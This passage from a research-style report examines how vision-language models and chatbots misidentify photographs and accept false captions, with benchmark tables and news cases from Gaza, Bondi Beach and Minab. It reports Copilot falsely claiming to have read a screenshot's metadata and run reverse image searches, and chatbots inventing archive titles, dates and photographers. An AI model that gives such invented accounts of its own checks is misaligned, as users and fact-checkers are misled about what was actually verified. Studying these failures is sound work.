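| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
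| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

When asked for a spouse or a parent, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture instead.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, report a much larger gap for seven models, 84.7% against 42.1%. Their questions cover digits, food and everyday objects as well as landmarks. They kept only questions that a model had already answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, which favours the named version. The direction of the gap is therefore more reliable than its size.

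One explanation is that the model identifies the subject too late to look up facts about it reliably. A language model processes its input in layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32. Cohen and colleagues ran it on two pictures and, at a chosen layer, replaced its internal representation of one picture with that of the other. When they replaced LeBron James with the Spotify logo at layer 14, the model named Spotify. From about layer 20 on, the swap made little difference, because the identity had already passed from the image tokens to the rest of the input. That leaves about 12 layers for looking up a fact, whereas a written name is available from the first layer.

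Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested this account on three LLaVA models. They ran each model's original language model on the written name and copied the output of some of its early layers into the vision-language model as it processed the picture. This corrected the vision-language model's answers to 35% of the questions that only the original language model had got right. Copying the same output into random positions corrected 16%. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the subject of the picture from a model's internal state. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers worked well only from the middle layers on. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have little or no accuracy gap, they worked from the start.

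Some of Cohen and colleagues' results don't fit the account. The LLaVA-MORE models identified some subjects within the first five layers, which should have left plenty of layers to recall facts about them. But the gap was no smaller for those subjects (18.2 and 18.3 points) than for those identified late (15.4 and 17.0 points). The models may identify a subject early, but that information may still not reach the words of the question early enough.

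These studies excluded every subject the model had misidentified, and they asked for facts rather than a yes or no. They suggest that models have a handicap in entity verification, because the wrong name is available from the first layer while the pictured person's identity may not be available until halfway through the model, leaving little processing to compare the two. That would lower d', but no one has measured the effect. The small gap in Qwen2-VL suggests that the handicap is less serious in newer models.

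### Faces and shapes without names

Models are better at comparing pictures when they have a word for what the pictures show. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a reference face and asked which of four faces in a second image showed the same person. The known faces were celebrities the model could recognise, and the unknown faces were AI-generated. All were East Asian men, so models could not use gender or ethnicity to find the match. A second task used stars and circles as known shapes and random squiggles as unknown ones. Guessing would score 25%.

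| Model | Known faces | Unknown faces | Known shapes | Unknown shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 54.1% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% | 93.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% | 99.7% | 57.1% |

The unknown faces were probably harder to tell apart in any case. When the researchers compared the 8B model's internal representations instead of its written answers, they could match 92.8% of the known faces but only 74.1% of the unknown ones.

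The shapes are better evidence that names matter, because the researchers could add the names themselves. After Qwen3-VL-2B learned to call each squiggle by an everyday word such as "cup", its accuracy on unknown shapes rose from 29.0% to 86.0%. With random strings of characters as names, it rose to 62.8%. Names aren't essential, though, because training the model directly to compare squiggles raised its accuracy to 98.7% on squiggles it had never seen and also made it better at matching faces.

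When a fact-checker gives the model a reference photograph, the comparison will work best for famous people, whom the model might have recognised anyway, and worst for private individuals.

### Copying the question

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, traced one form of textual influence to specific parts of a model. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. They asked each model how many objects a picture showed and kept the pictures whose objects it counted correctly. Then they overstated the number, for example by telling the model to "Describe the four waterlilies" when there were three.

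When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, even though the question stated a false one. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number in up to 80–90% of answers, and one described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models had been less confident in their original answers for larger counts, even though those answers were correct. So a model may be able to answer a neutral question correctly and still accept a false premise when the question contains one.

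Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small units that copy information from one part of the input to another. The researchers disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, and counted how often the answer switched from the false number to the true one. They then disabled the heads that had produced the most switches all at once, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

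| Model | False number repeated: all heads active | Random heads disabled | Selected heads disabled | True number given: all heads active | Selected heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

The same heads also affected answers about colour. When the prompt mentioned a purple banana and the picture showed a yellow one, disabling these heads cut the share of answers that accepted the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but use the same language model, and they share five of their ten most important heads. The copying therefore seems to come mainly from the language model.

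Disabling the heads changed accuracy on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects, by at most one point. Rudman and colleagues expected this because POPE's questions don't presuppose anything false. The result suggests that these heads carry over what a question presupposes, which is different from a general tendency to say yes. KnowHal's questions about London Bridge similarly presuppose a false name, so the same heads may be involved, but the study didn't test names.

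The surrounding text can also make it hard for a model to reject a false statement. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in the blank in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach," for a picture in which the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. Sometimes a model kept the wrong word that the text alone had suggested. On follow-up questions about those pictures, four small models confirmed the correct pairings, such as women with soccer, 74% to 89% of the time, but rejected the swapped pairings only 16% to 30% of the time. When the models had corrected their first guess after seeing the picture, they rejected the swapped pairings 53% to 61% of the time.

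Fang and colleagues selected the first group because the models got the caption wrong, so those rates don't show how common the problem is. They do show that a model can confirm both what is in a picture and a false alternative. A test of captions that asks only about true names would miss this.

### Moving attention away from the opening

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines yes-or-no answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's input has three parts: a fixed opening with general instructions, the image, and the user's question. In each layer, attention weights that add up to 1 determine how much information a token takes from each part. Earlier studies found that the opening often gets more than 70% of the weight, although it contains nothing about the image.

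In the last eight layers, the researchers moved all the weight on the opening to the image and the question, in proportion to the weight each already had. For example, weights of 70% for the opening, 10% for the image and 20% for the question would become 0%, 33% and 67%. They compared the model's answers before and after this change on six benchmarks. In the table, d' and c are calculated from the published accuracy, yes rate and share of true claims, assuming that every answer was a yes or a no.

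| Benchmark | Accuracy | Yes rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | 60.2% → 66.0% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5% → 62.8% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| Winoground | 53.4% → 57.9% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6% → 53.3% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| BEAF | 83.7% → 88.4% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
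| MME | 79.0% → 72.8% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

The intervention moved the response criterion (c) towards no on every benchmark, while sensitivity (d') stayed about the same or fell. Accuracy rose where the model had been biased towards yes and fell on MME, where it was already biased towards no.

Chan and colleagues explain the MME results differently, arguing that attention to the opening makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the picture, which is good enough for recognising a landmark or a film poster but not for noticing small differences. A shift in the threshold explains the same results more simply. It also explains why the intervention hardly helped on NaturalBench questions with the options A and B, where accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. A bias towards yes can't affect those questions, so if the intervention had improved perception, accuracy on them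 should have risen more.

In one case, the researchers asked a model whether a picture of strawberries on a pizza showed a normal scene. The intervention changed the answer from yes to no, but the model's explanation described the scene as unusual both with and without it.

The study is also evidence against the common idea that models say yes because they pay too little attention to the image. On HallusionBench, moving all of the opening's weight to the question raised accuracy to 58.0%, while moving it all to the image gave 51.5%. Moving weight from the question to the image gave only 47.2%.

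Researchers have credited better perception for gains that came from a shift in a model's threshold for saying yes. Contrastive decoding runs a model a second time on a degraded input, such as a distorted image, and steers the final answer away from the output of that second run. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows that one such method, VCD, raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a version of POPE with random decoys, where the model had said yes too rarely. The gain came from raising the yes rate from 39.2% to 46.4%, while sensitivity (d'), calculated from these figures, fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. On a version with harder decoys, where the model already said yes slightly too often, VCD raised the yes rate again and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

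### Which predictions have been tested on names

The recognition studies mostly use named people and places, but they measure naming, factual recall or matching. None of them reports hit rates and false-acceptance rates for a supplied name before and after recognition improves, so the prediction about d' is untested on named entities.

The interventions on textual pull do measure responses to false statements, but the statements are about counts, colours and objects. MME comes closest to testing named places, since some of its questions name a landmark, such as "Is this a photo of Porte Guillaume-Lion?" The predicted shift in c occurred on MME, but Chan and colleagues don't separate landmarks from scenes and artworks.

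Results on named entities support both explanations. On KnowHal, Doubao-Seed-2-Mini often failed to object to a false name for a subject it could identify, which suggests that the text caused the errors. In GeoVerify, the models accepted no claims about a plain grey image, and their false acceptances depended on the street looking roughly right. This suggests weak recognition combined with a low threshold for accepting a claim.

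Researchers could distinguish between the explanations with the four-question test that Vo and colleagues used, which has one true name and three false ones for each picture. They could run it before and after ClueRL, and before and after disabling the copying heads, and report the answers to true and false names separately.

### Larger models and written reasoning

Size alone doesn't remove either problem. Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters, but its accuracy on factual questions fell from 68% to 56% when a picture replaced the name. Gemma 3, with 12 billion, showed no drop. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that extensive training on images matters more than size, since Gemma 3 learned from images and text together and Qwen2.5-VL was trained heavily on images later.

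The evidence on how strongly text sways models is also mixed. Larger models were better at overriding misleading text in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but KnowHal found exceptions. The attention intervention no longer gave consistent gains in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and it improved accuracy by at most 0.5% in Qwen2-VL. This adjustment is therefore unlikely to stop newer models from saying yes to things that are not in the photograph.

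Reasoning before answering can help a model use what it recognises. Venhoff and colleagues asked the same kinds of factual question with and without step-by-step reasoning, and only about subjects the model had identified.

| Model | Subject named, no reasoning | Subject pictured, no reasoning | Subject pictured, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
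| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |

Once a model has written the right name, it can recall the fact as it would for a text question, but this doesn't work when it has no name to write. On unknown shapes, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.7%, and Shahgir and colleagues found that the model invented misleading descriptions. On faces, reasoning made little difference for the 8B model but lowered the 2B model's accuracy on known faces from 77.1% to 59.2%.

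A model has more trouble reaching the right name once a wrong one is in the text. In the clue experiment by Min and colleagues, inserting the clue just after the model's first wrong name raised accuracy by 7.2 points, about half the gain from inserting it just before that name. A general description inserted after the wrong name didn't help. The wrong names in that experiment were the models' own guesses, but when a user asks about a false caption, the wrong name is already in the prompt when the model starts its answer.

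## What happens when people ask chatbots about news photographs

In August 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center showed seven chatbots ten news photographs by photojournalists from major agencies. It asked them whether each photograph was real and what its location, date and source were. The chatbots could search the web, and a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

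According to CJR, 14 of the 280 answers (5%) had the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered 40 of the 280 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of those 14 answers, and the other six gave about three in total.

This was a strict test because a chatbot that named the right city and day still failed if it got the photographer wrong, an error few people asking about a news picture would mind. The chatbots did best on location, worse on date and worst on the photographer. They declined less often with "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" turned on, but the extra answers weren't necessarily correct.

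All ten photographs were genuine, yet every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which GPT-5 replaced, called six of them AI-generated. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza fake on the grounds that its search hadn't found the picture at any reputable outlet. Some chatbots called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse.

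### Two routes to a wrong name

Most of the chatbots searched the web using their own descriptions of a picture and refined the search as they went, so an early mistake affected everything that followed. Grok correctly read "Venice Beach" on a shirt in the photograph of the Valencia flood, but wrongly narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. It then reasonably chose Italy because the number plate and the buildings looked European.

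The chatbots that mistook Pope Leo XIV for Francis or Benedict XVI went wrong in another way. Most of them recognised the Vatican but not the man, who had become pope only that month. The Tow Center suggests that pictures of his predecessors are far more common than pictures of him, which would make Francis the most likely answer for a pope at the Vatican. The wrong name then led the chatbots to the wrong date and photographer. Comparing the face with a recent portrait of Leo might have prevented the mistake, but would not have helped with the shirt.

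Chatbots can also make up how they checked a picture. Copilot received a screenshot of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar and claimed to have read the photograph's metadata, though the screenshot contained none. It also claimed to have run reverse image searches on three services. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

### Real photographs, wrong countries

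On 9 June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of troops sleeping on floors during their deployment to Los Angeles. A user who wondered why the pictures were grainy asked ChatGPT about them, and it said they were taken at Kabul airport during the American evacuation of 2021. It gave a title, a date supposedly from the metadata and the name of a US military image archive. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, searched that archive and found no match. Reverse image searches found no copies older than 9 June, when the *San Francisco Chronicle* first published the pictures. Grok also linked them to Afghanistan. The ChatGPT user later withdrew the claim, but other people had already repeated it as proof that Newsom was lying.

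Seven weeks later, Grok wrongly told users that an Associated Press photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza City showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014. One user asked "is this picture from 2014", and Grok answered yes, as Dirga (2025) reported in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* for AAP. This is a rare documented case of a chatbot wrongly answering yes to a direct question about a photograph. The user mentioned only the year, and Grok added the girl's identity and the place.

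Grok's details also changed between answers. It dated the photograph to 11 August 2014 in a reply that Dirga quotes, and to 10 August in one quoted by the German broadcaster DW in *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025). It probably had no dated record of this picture. Reuters photographers did take pictures of Yazidi girls in August 2014, and Dirga found one who vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza. On 28 July, Grok corrected its answer and named the right photographer, but it repeated the error the next day.

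Grok said that at least three other photographs of malnourished people in Gaza were from Yemen. One, of a mother and her two-year-old son, was in a post by the US senator Bernie Sanders. When a user asked what year the images were from, Grok said 2016. The second was the picture of Mariam Dawwas. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, also placed it in Yemen, even though Mistral trains Le Chat partly on articles from AFP, the agency that published the photograph. The third was another AFP picture, and Grok's answer led people to accuse the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation, according to *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025). Yemen's famine produced many similar pictures years earlier, so the models may have made the same kind of mistake as with the pope and named the subject most common in their training data.

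After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the bystander who had disarmed one of the attackers. AFP reported in *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, published by The Standard, that Grok identified him as an Israeli hostage. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* quotes the reply, which begins "Yes, the man in the image is Guy Gilboa-Dalal" and claims that the hostage's family had confirmed it. The "yes" suggests that the user may have offered the name, but the article doesn't include the question.

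### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Grok wrongly told some users that pictures of the graves came from Jakarta and gave others a different explanation, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026). Some opposition accounts had called the minister's photograph AI-generated, but later verification confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026).

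Grok also assigned footage of the school to two other attacks, in Peshawar in 2014 and in Kabul in 2021. The Kabul answer may have come from other posts, since RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* notes that some X users were already claiming the footage was propaganda. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Spanish fact-checkers found that Grok kept saying for hours that a genuine image of the destruction was old, and accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence. A false name can therefore reach a chatbot through its search results, even when the user's question doesn't contain one. Most laboratory tests don't cover this because they give the model only the picture and the prompt.

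A misread detail can also lead a chatbot to name the wrong country, as with the shirt in Valencia. Grok identified a genuine video from Tehran as being from Italy, citing "Italian tricolor flags". Iran's flag has the same three colours as Italy's.

Grok sometimes corrected its mistakes when users challenged it. It accepted that one Bondi Beach clip was real after a user pressed it to look again. But when X's head of product told it to revise its claim that a video of fires in Tehran showed California in 2017, it repeated the claim and said it had checked again. In the experiments by Islam and colleagues, Grok 4.2 was the model least likely to abandon its first answer under pressure. Keeping the first answer helps when it is right, as it always was in those experiments.

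### Full Fact's 39 errors

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about the claims it was checking. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and asked it just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. Its published list has 33 entries from before the articles came out and six from after, and one entry can cover several models.

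Many of the 33 cases concern whether a picture was AI-generated, which is a different task, and a few involve no picture. In ten, a model gave the wrong place, event or date for a picture or video, and AI generation was not at issue. Only the traffic jam was a still image.

| What it showed | Wrong answer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gas explosion in Russia | Large fire in Belfast | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok |
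| Religious procession in Poland | Protest in Southampton | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| | Polish farmers protesting | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Traffic jam in Armenia | People trying to leave Crimea | Grok |
| | Burning Man festival, Nevada | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Objects thrown at police vehicles | Belfast after a knife attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Spanish football fans | Protest in Albania | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok |
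| Unite the Kingdom march, September 2025 | The march of May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT |
| Gujarati community event in Blackburn | UK council meeting | Grok |
| | Handforth Parish Council, December 2020 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Green Party campaign video in Bengali | Election win celebration | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok |
| Fire in Saudi Arabia, 2022 | Tel Aviv | Grok |
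| Fire in Glasgow | Tel Aviv | Grok, ChatGPT |
| | Old footage | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

These answers contain two different errors. Grok and ChatGPT confirmed the false caption when they placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead invented a new location, placing the Armenian traffic jam at a festival in Nevada. It might have correctly answered no if someone had asked whether the picture showed Crimea.

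### What the companies replied

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection for software developers, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app. Google objected to "out-of-date Gemini models" accessed through a developer channel. X didn't respond.

Ordinary users have received the same kinds of answers, although the objection about access is reasonable because an app can have different instructions and search tools. On X, Grok placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, as it did in Full Fact's trial. The Tow Center's 2025 test included consumer features, such as Perplexity's Pro Search, and still few of the answers were correct.

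Google's complaint about old models applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Removing those two would still leave all ten entries in the table, because another model also made an error on each item. Four of the entries include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact describes as part of Google's most recent generation of models.

Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact contacted it, and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. By then, Gemini could find Full Fact's published articles. In Full Fact's own second round of questions, every model that had been wrong about the Green Party video answered correctly once the fact-check was online, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still misdated the Unite the Kingdom march. Google's retest shows that the website could give the right answers after publication, but users need help most before a fact-check exists.

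OpenAI's strongest point is that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that couldn't open a link would have had only the question and any search results to work from. That might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. Some of the 39 errors may not be failures of image recognition, but they would still mislead a user who pasted in the same link, and a chatbot should tell the user when it can't see a picture.

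### Where chatbots do well

Chatbots look much better when asked where an ordinary photograph was taken. In June 2025 Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photographs from every continent. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, did better than the image search tool Google Lens, "but not by much", according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). The other models did worse than Lens. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, had said that April that models had "improved dramatically" at this since 2023 (quoted by Willison, 2025).

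Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models, dropping five photographs because it had published them in the meantime. It scored answers from 0 to 10, and Google's AI Mode did best, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. AI Mode was the only model to identify the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel. Most older models had identified the country but not the town, and many of them gave Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro gave a beach in France.

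Bellingcat found GPT-5 considerably worse than o4-mini-high, while the Tow Center found it better. Both results can be right because the two tests used different photographs. The Tow Center used pictures that news sites had published widely, and GPT-5 sometimes appeared to run a real reverse image search, which could find the original. Bellingcat used unpublished holiday photographs, so the models had to rely on what was visible in them. A good result on one kind of photograph is weak evidence about the other.

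Bellingcat's scoring also suits an investigator looking for leads better than a reader who wants a yes or no. A model that made no attempt received the lowest score, 0, so declining to answer could never score higher than a wrong guess. Most of the models named a wrong place at some point, and even AI Mode sometimes did so confidently. Skill at geolocation also does not carry over to other checks. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) found that AI Mode told users a picture of a Philippine politician was authentic, although its creator had made it with Google's own image generator.

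Professionals can use these leads because they check them. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact location. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told CJR that models sometimes point out details he might not notice immediately.

### What the cases can't measure

The documented cases prove that chatbots misidentify genuine news photographs in ordinary use, but they don't show how often. RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February 2026, up from a daily average of 1.27 million. If one in a hundred of that day's mentions asked about a picture, an error rate of 1% would have produced 180 wrong answers, and a rate of 40% would have produced 7,200. Fact-checkers would have reported only a few of them at either rate.

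Full Fact's list has the same limitation, because it doesn't give the total number of questions asked. Its reporters also chose claims that needed checking, so the errors come from an unusually difficult set. A model that accepts every caption would do badly on such a set and much better on ordinary news pictures, most of which have accurate captions.

The cases are also a poor guide to which chatbot is worst. Grok answers in public under posts on X, where journalists can find its mistakes, while most conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are private. It is fairer to compare chatbots on the same picture. When an altered photograph of a White House dinner circulated in September 2026, Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said the evidence was insufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo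 as Real* (2026). This comparison covers only one picture and tests whether a chatbot can detect editing.

In many of the best-known cases, including the pictures from Los Angeles, Gaza and Minab, chatbots rejected true captions rather than confirming false ones. In a yes-or-no test, those answers would lower the hit rate and leave the false-acceptance rate unchanged. The Glasgow fire is the clearest case of a chatbot accepting a false caption, but the user had only asked Grok "what do you think about it?" Grok answered that the video was "consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris impacts", which may have been true of any large building fire.

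## What the error rates mean for fact-checking

How far a fact-checker can trust a model's yes depends on the model's error rates and on how many of the claims are false to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds that a confirmed claim is true = (true claims ÷ false claims) × (H ÷ F)

The first ratio is the prior odds that the claim is true, before anyone asks the model. If a model accepts true and false claims equally often, H ÷ F is 1 and its yes doesn't change those odds.

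The table applies the rule to 1,000 claims and the two models from the earlier example. Model A has an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.6, and Model B has an H of 0.4 and an F of 0.1.

| | Model A, 50% false | Model B, 50% false | Model A, 20% false | Model B, 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims confirmed | 450 | 200 | 720 | 320 |
| False claims confirmed | 300 | 50 | 120 | 20 |
| True claims rejected | 50 | 300 | 80 | 480 |
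| False claims rejected | 200 | 450 | 80 | 180 |
| Odds that a yes is right | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Yes answers that are right | 60% | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| No answers that are right | 80% | 60% | 50% | 27% |

If half of 1,000 claims are false, Model A confirms 750 claims, of which 300 are false. Model B confirms 250, of which 50 are false, but it also rejects 300 true claims. If only 20% of the claims are false, 86% of Model A's yes answers are right, compared with 80% if every claim were accepted. Model B's yes answers are right 94% of the time, but nearly three quarters of its no answers are wrong.

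Across all distances in GeoVerify, the ratio H ÷ F was 2.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.6 for Claude Opus 5. If half of the claims were false, a yes from Gemini would be right 73% of the time and a yes from Claude 78% of the time. For a yes to be right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be 19, or 4.75 if only a fifth of the claims were false. Gemini's ratio was 27 when the false place was on a different continent from the real one and 1.2 when it was a street away, so the model can be very useful against captions that name a distant place but almost useless against those that name a nearby one.

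### Which mistake costs more

If half of the claims are false, Model A makes 250 more false confirmations than Model B but 250 fewer wrong rejections, so Model B is better if a false confirmation does more harm than a wrong rejection. If 20% are false, Model A makes 100 more false confirmations but 400 fewer wrong rejections, so Model B is better only if a false confirmation is more than four times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

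In fact-checking, a false confirmation usually does more harm than a wrong rejection, because it makes a misleading caption look as if someone had checked it. The harm from a wrong rejection depends on how the answer is used. A newsroom that treats a no as "not yet confirmed" loses some time, but a chatbot that publishes it as a verdict can discredit real evidence, as Grok did with photographs from Gaza.

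Delivery platforms have different priorities, because most drivers probably tell the truth. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drivers stopped a street away from the right address. At the rates Zhang and Wang measured, Gemini would catch about 4 of the 20 and wrongly reject about 64 honest drivers. Claude Opus 5 would catch about 13 and wrongly reject more than 500. A platform that withheld pay whenever the model answered no would do far more harm with Claude, although Claude's F is much lower.

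A false yes is most serious when police are trying to identify a suspect, and comparing more people makes one more likely. If investigators compare a picture with 10,000 people, one of whom is the right person, about ten innocent people will match at an F of 0.1%. Gemma 4 recognised 93% of same-person pairs at that threshold, so the odds that any given match is the right person would be about 1 to 11. Only four of the nine models that Öztürk and colleagues tested gave scores fine-grained enough to set F at 0.1%.

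### Searching for where the picture came from

A program that can search for outside evidence judges posts much more accurately than one that has only the picture and caption. Ni's SAFE-MR system splits a post into up to six statements, retrieves web pages, and estimates whether each page supports or refutes each statement. It judged 84.6% of 600 test posts correctly when it had good evidence and 64.3% when it had none.

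A program's error rates also depend on what it searches for. *MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of AI generation, compare the picture with the headline, search the web for the headline's claims and combine the results into a verdict. It caught 69.7% of genuine photographs paired with the wrong story but rejected 34.3% of authentic posts. Without the web search, those figures fell to 67.3% and 23.7%.

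The search hardly helped with mismatched photographs. MERIT sends text questions to a search engine, and the results mostly show whether the event happened, not whether the picture shows it. MERIT did better overall than an older system, MMD-Agent, but only slightly better on mismatched photographs. When Shopnil and colleagues ran MMD-Agent with the same model, it caught 66.7% of them, slightly fewer than MERIT, but accepted more of the authentic posts (71.3%).

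UNMATCH, by Li and colleagues, uses no search. It compares parts of the claim with parts of the image and passes the results to a small classifier. Its balanced accuracy on 838 pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes was 71.1%. A classifier that read only the claims reached 60.3%, so the wording alone was enough for about half of the improvement over guessing.

The next table gives H and F for the three systems. The values for SAFE-MR and UNMATCH are estimates calculated from their published accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false pairs).

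| System | Test | H | F | H ÷ F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | Mismatched photographs | 66% | 30% | 2.2 |
| MERIT without web search | Mismatched photographs | 76% | 33% | 2.3 |
| SAFE-MR | VERITE, posts from fact-checking sites | 77% | 22% | 3.5 |
| SAFE-MR's basic version, same evidence | VERITE | 78% | 31% | 2.5 |
| UNMATCH | Snopes pairs | 60% | 18% | 3.4 |

The tests differ too much for this table to rank the systems. None of the three gives separate results for wrong persons, places and events, and the false pairs for UNMATCH include manipulated pictures. But the two rows for VERITE are comparable. SAFE-MR's extra steps for weighing evidence lowered F by about nine points and left H almost unchanged, so the improvement is real and not just the result of answering no more often. If half of the posts were false, more than one in five of SAFE-MR's yes answers would still be wrong.

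### When the search misleads

A search can miss the original. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) submitted 16 frames from each of a set of misleading videos to Google Lens, which found the original video in 26% of cases. Repeated text searches found it in up to 60%. Lens works best when a frame matches a thumbnail or cover image, so still photographs may be easier to trace.

A model can also find the right answer and reject it. *REVERSE* (2026) trains a model to locate photographs with search tools, and found that image search was the most useful tool. In one case, the search results clearly pointed to Zuccotti Park in New York. Without this training, Qwen3-VL-4B rejected that result because the buildings looked more like Chicago, searched again and gave the wrong city. The trained model recognised the sculpture in the park and answered correctly.

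The most troublesome search results for a fact-checker are pages that repeat the false caption. If a photograph has gone viral falsely captioned as City A, a reverse-image search will return posts that say City A, and a model may count them as confirmation. *EviScene* (2026) therefore instructs its model to treat reverse-image results as "unverified candidates, not proof of a match" and to establish the place and date separately.

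The odds formula shows why copies are misleading. Suppose a supporting page is three times as likely to turn up for a true caption as for a false one. Two pages from independent sources multiply the odds that the caption is true by nine, but a page and its copy multiply them only by three. SAFE-MR tries to allow for this by grouping pages that come from one source. Answers from one model asked twice, or from two models that learned from the same mislabelled pictures, are not independent either.

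Someone who wants a false caption to pass a fact-check can also fabricate evidence. In *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write short texts that described the person or thing named in a caption, or that supported or refuted the caption. They also used an image generator to make new versions of the photographs. Adding this material to genuine search results lowered the accuracy of existing detectors by more than nine percentage points. Ni found drops of 10.7 points in SAFE-MR's basic version and 6.4 points in the full system after adding misleading evidence.

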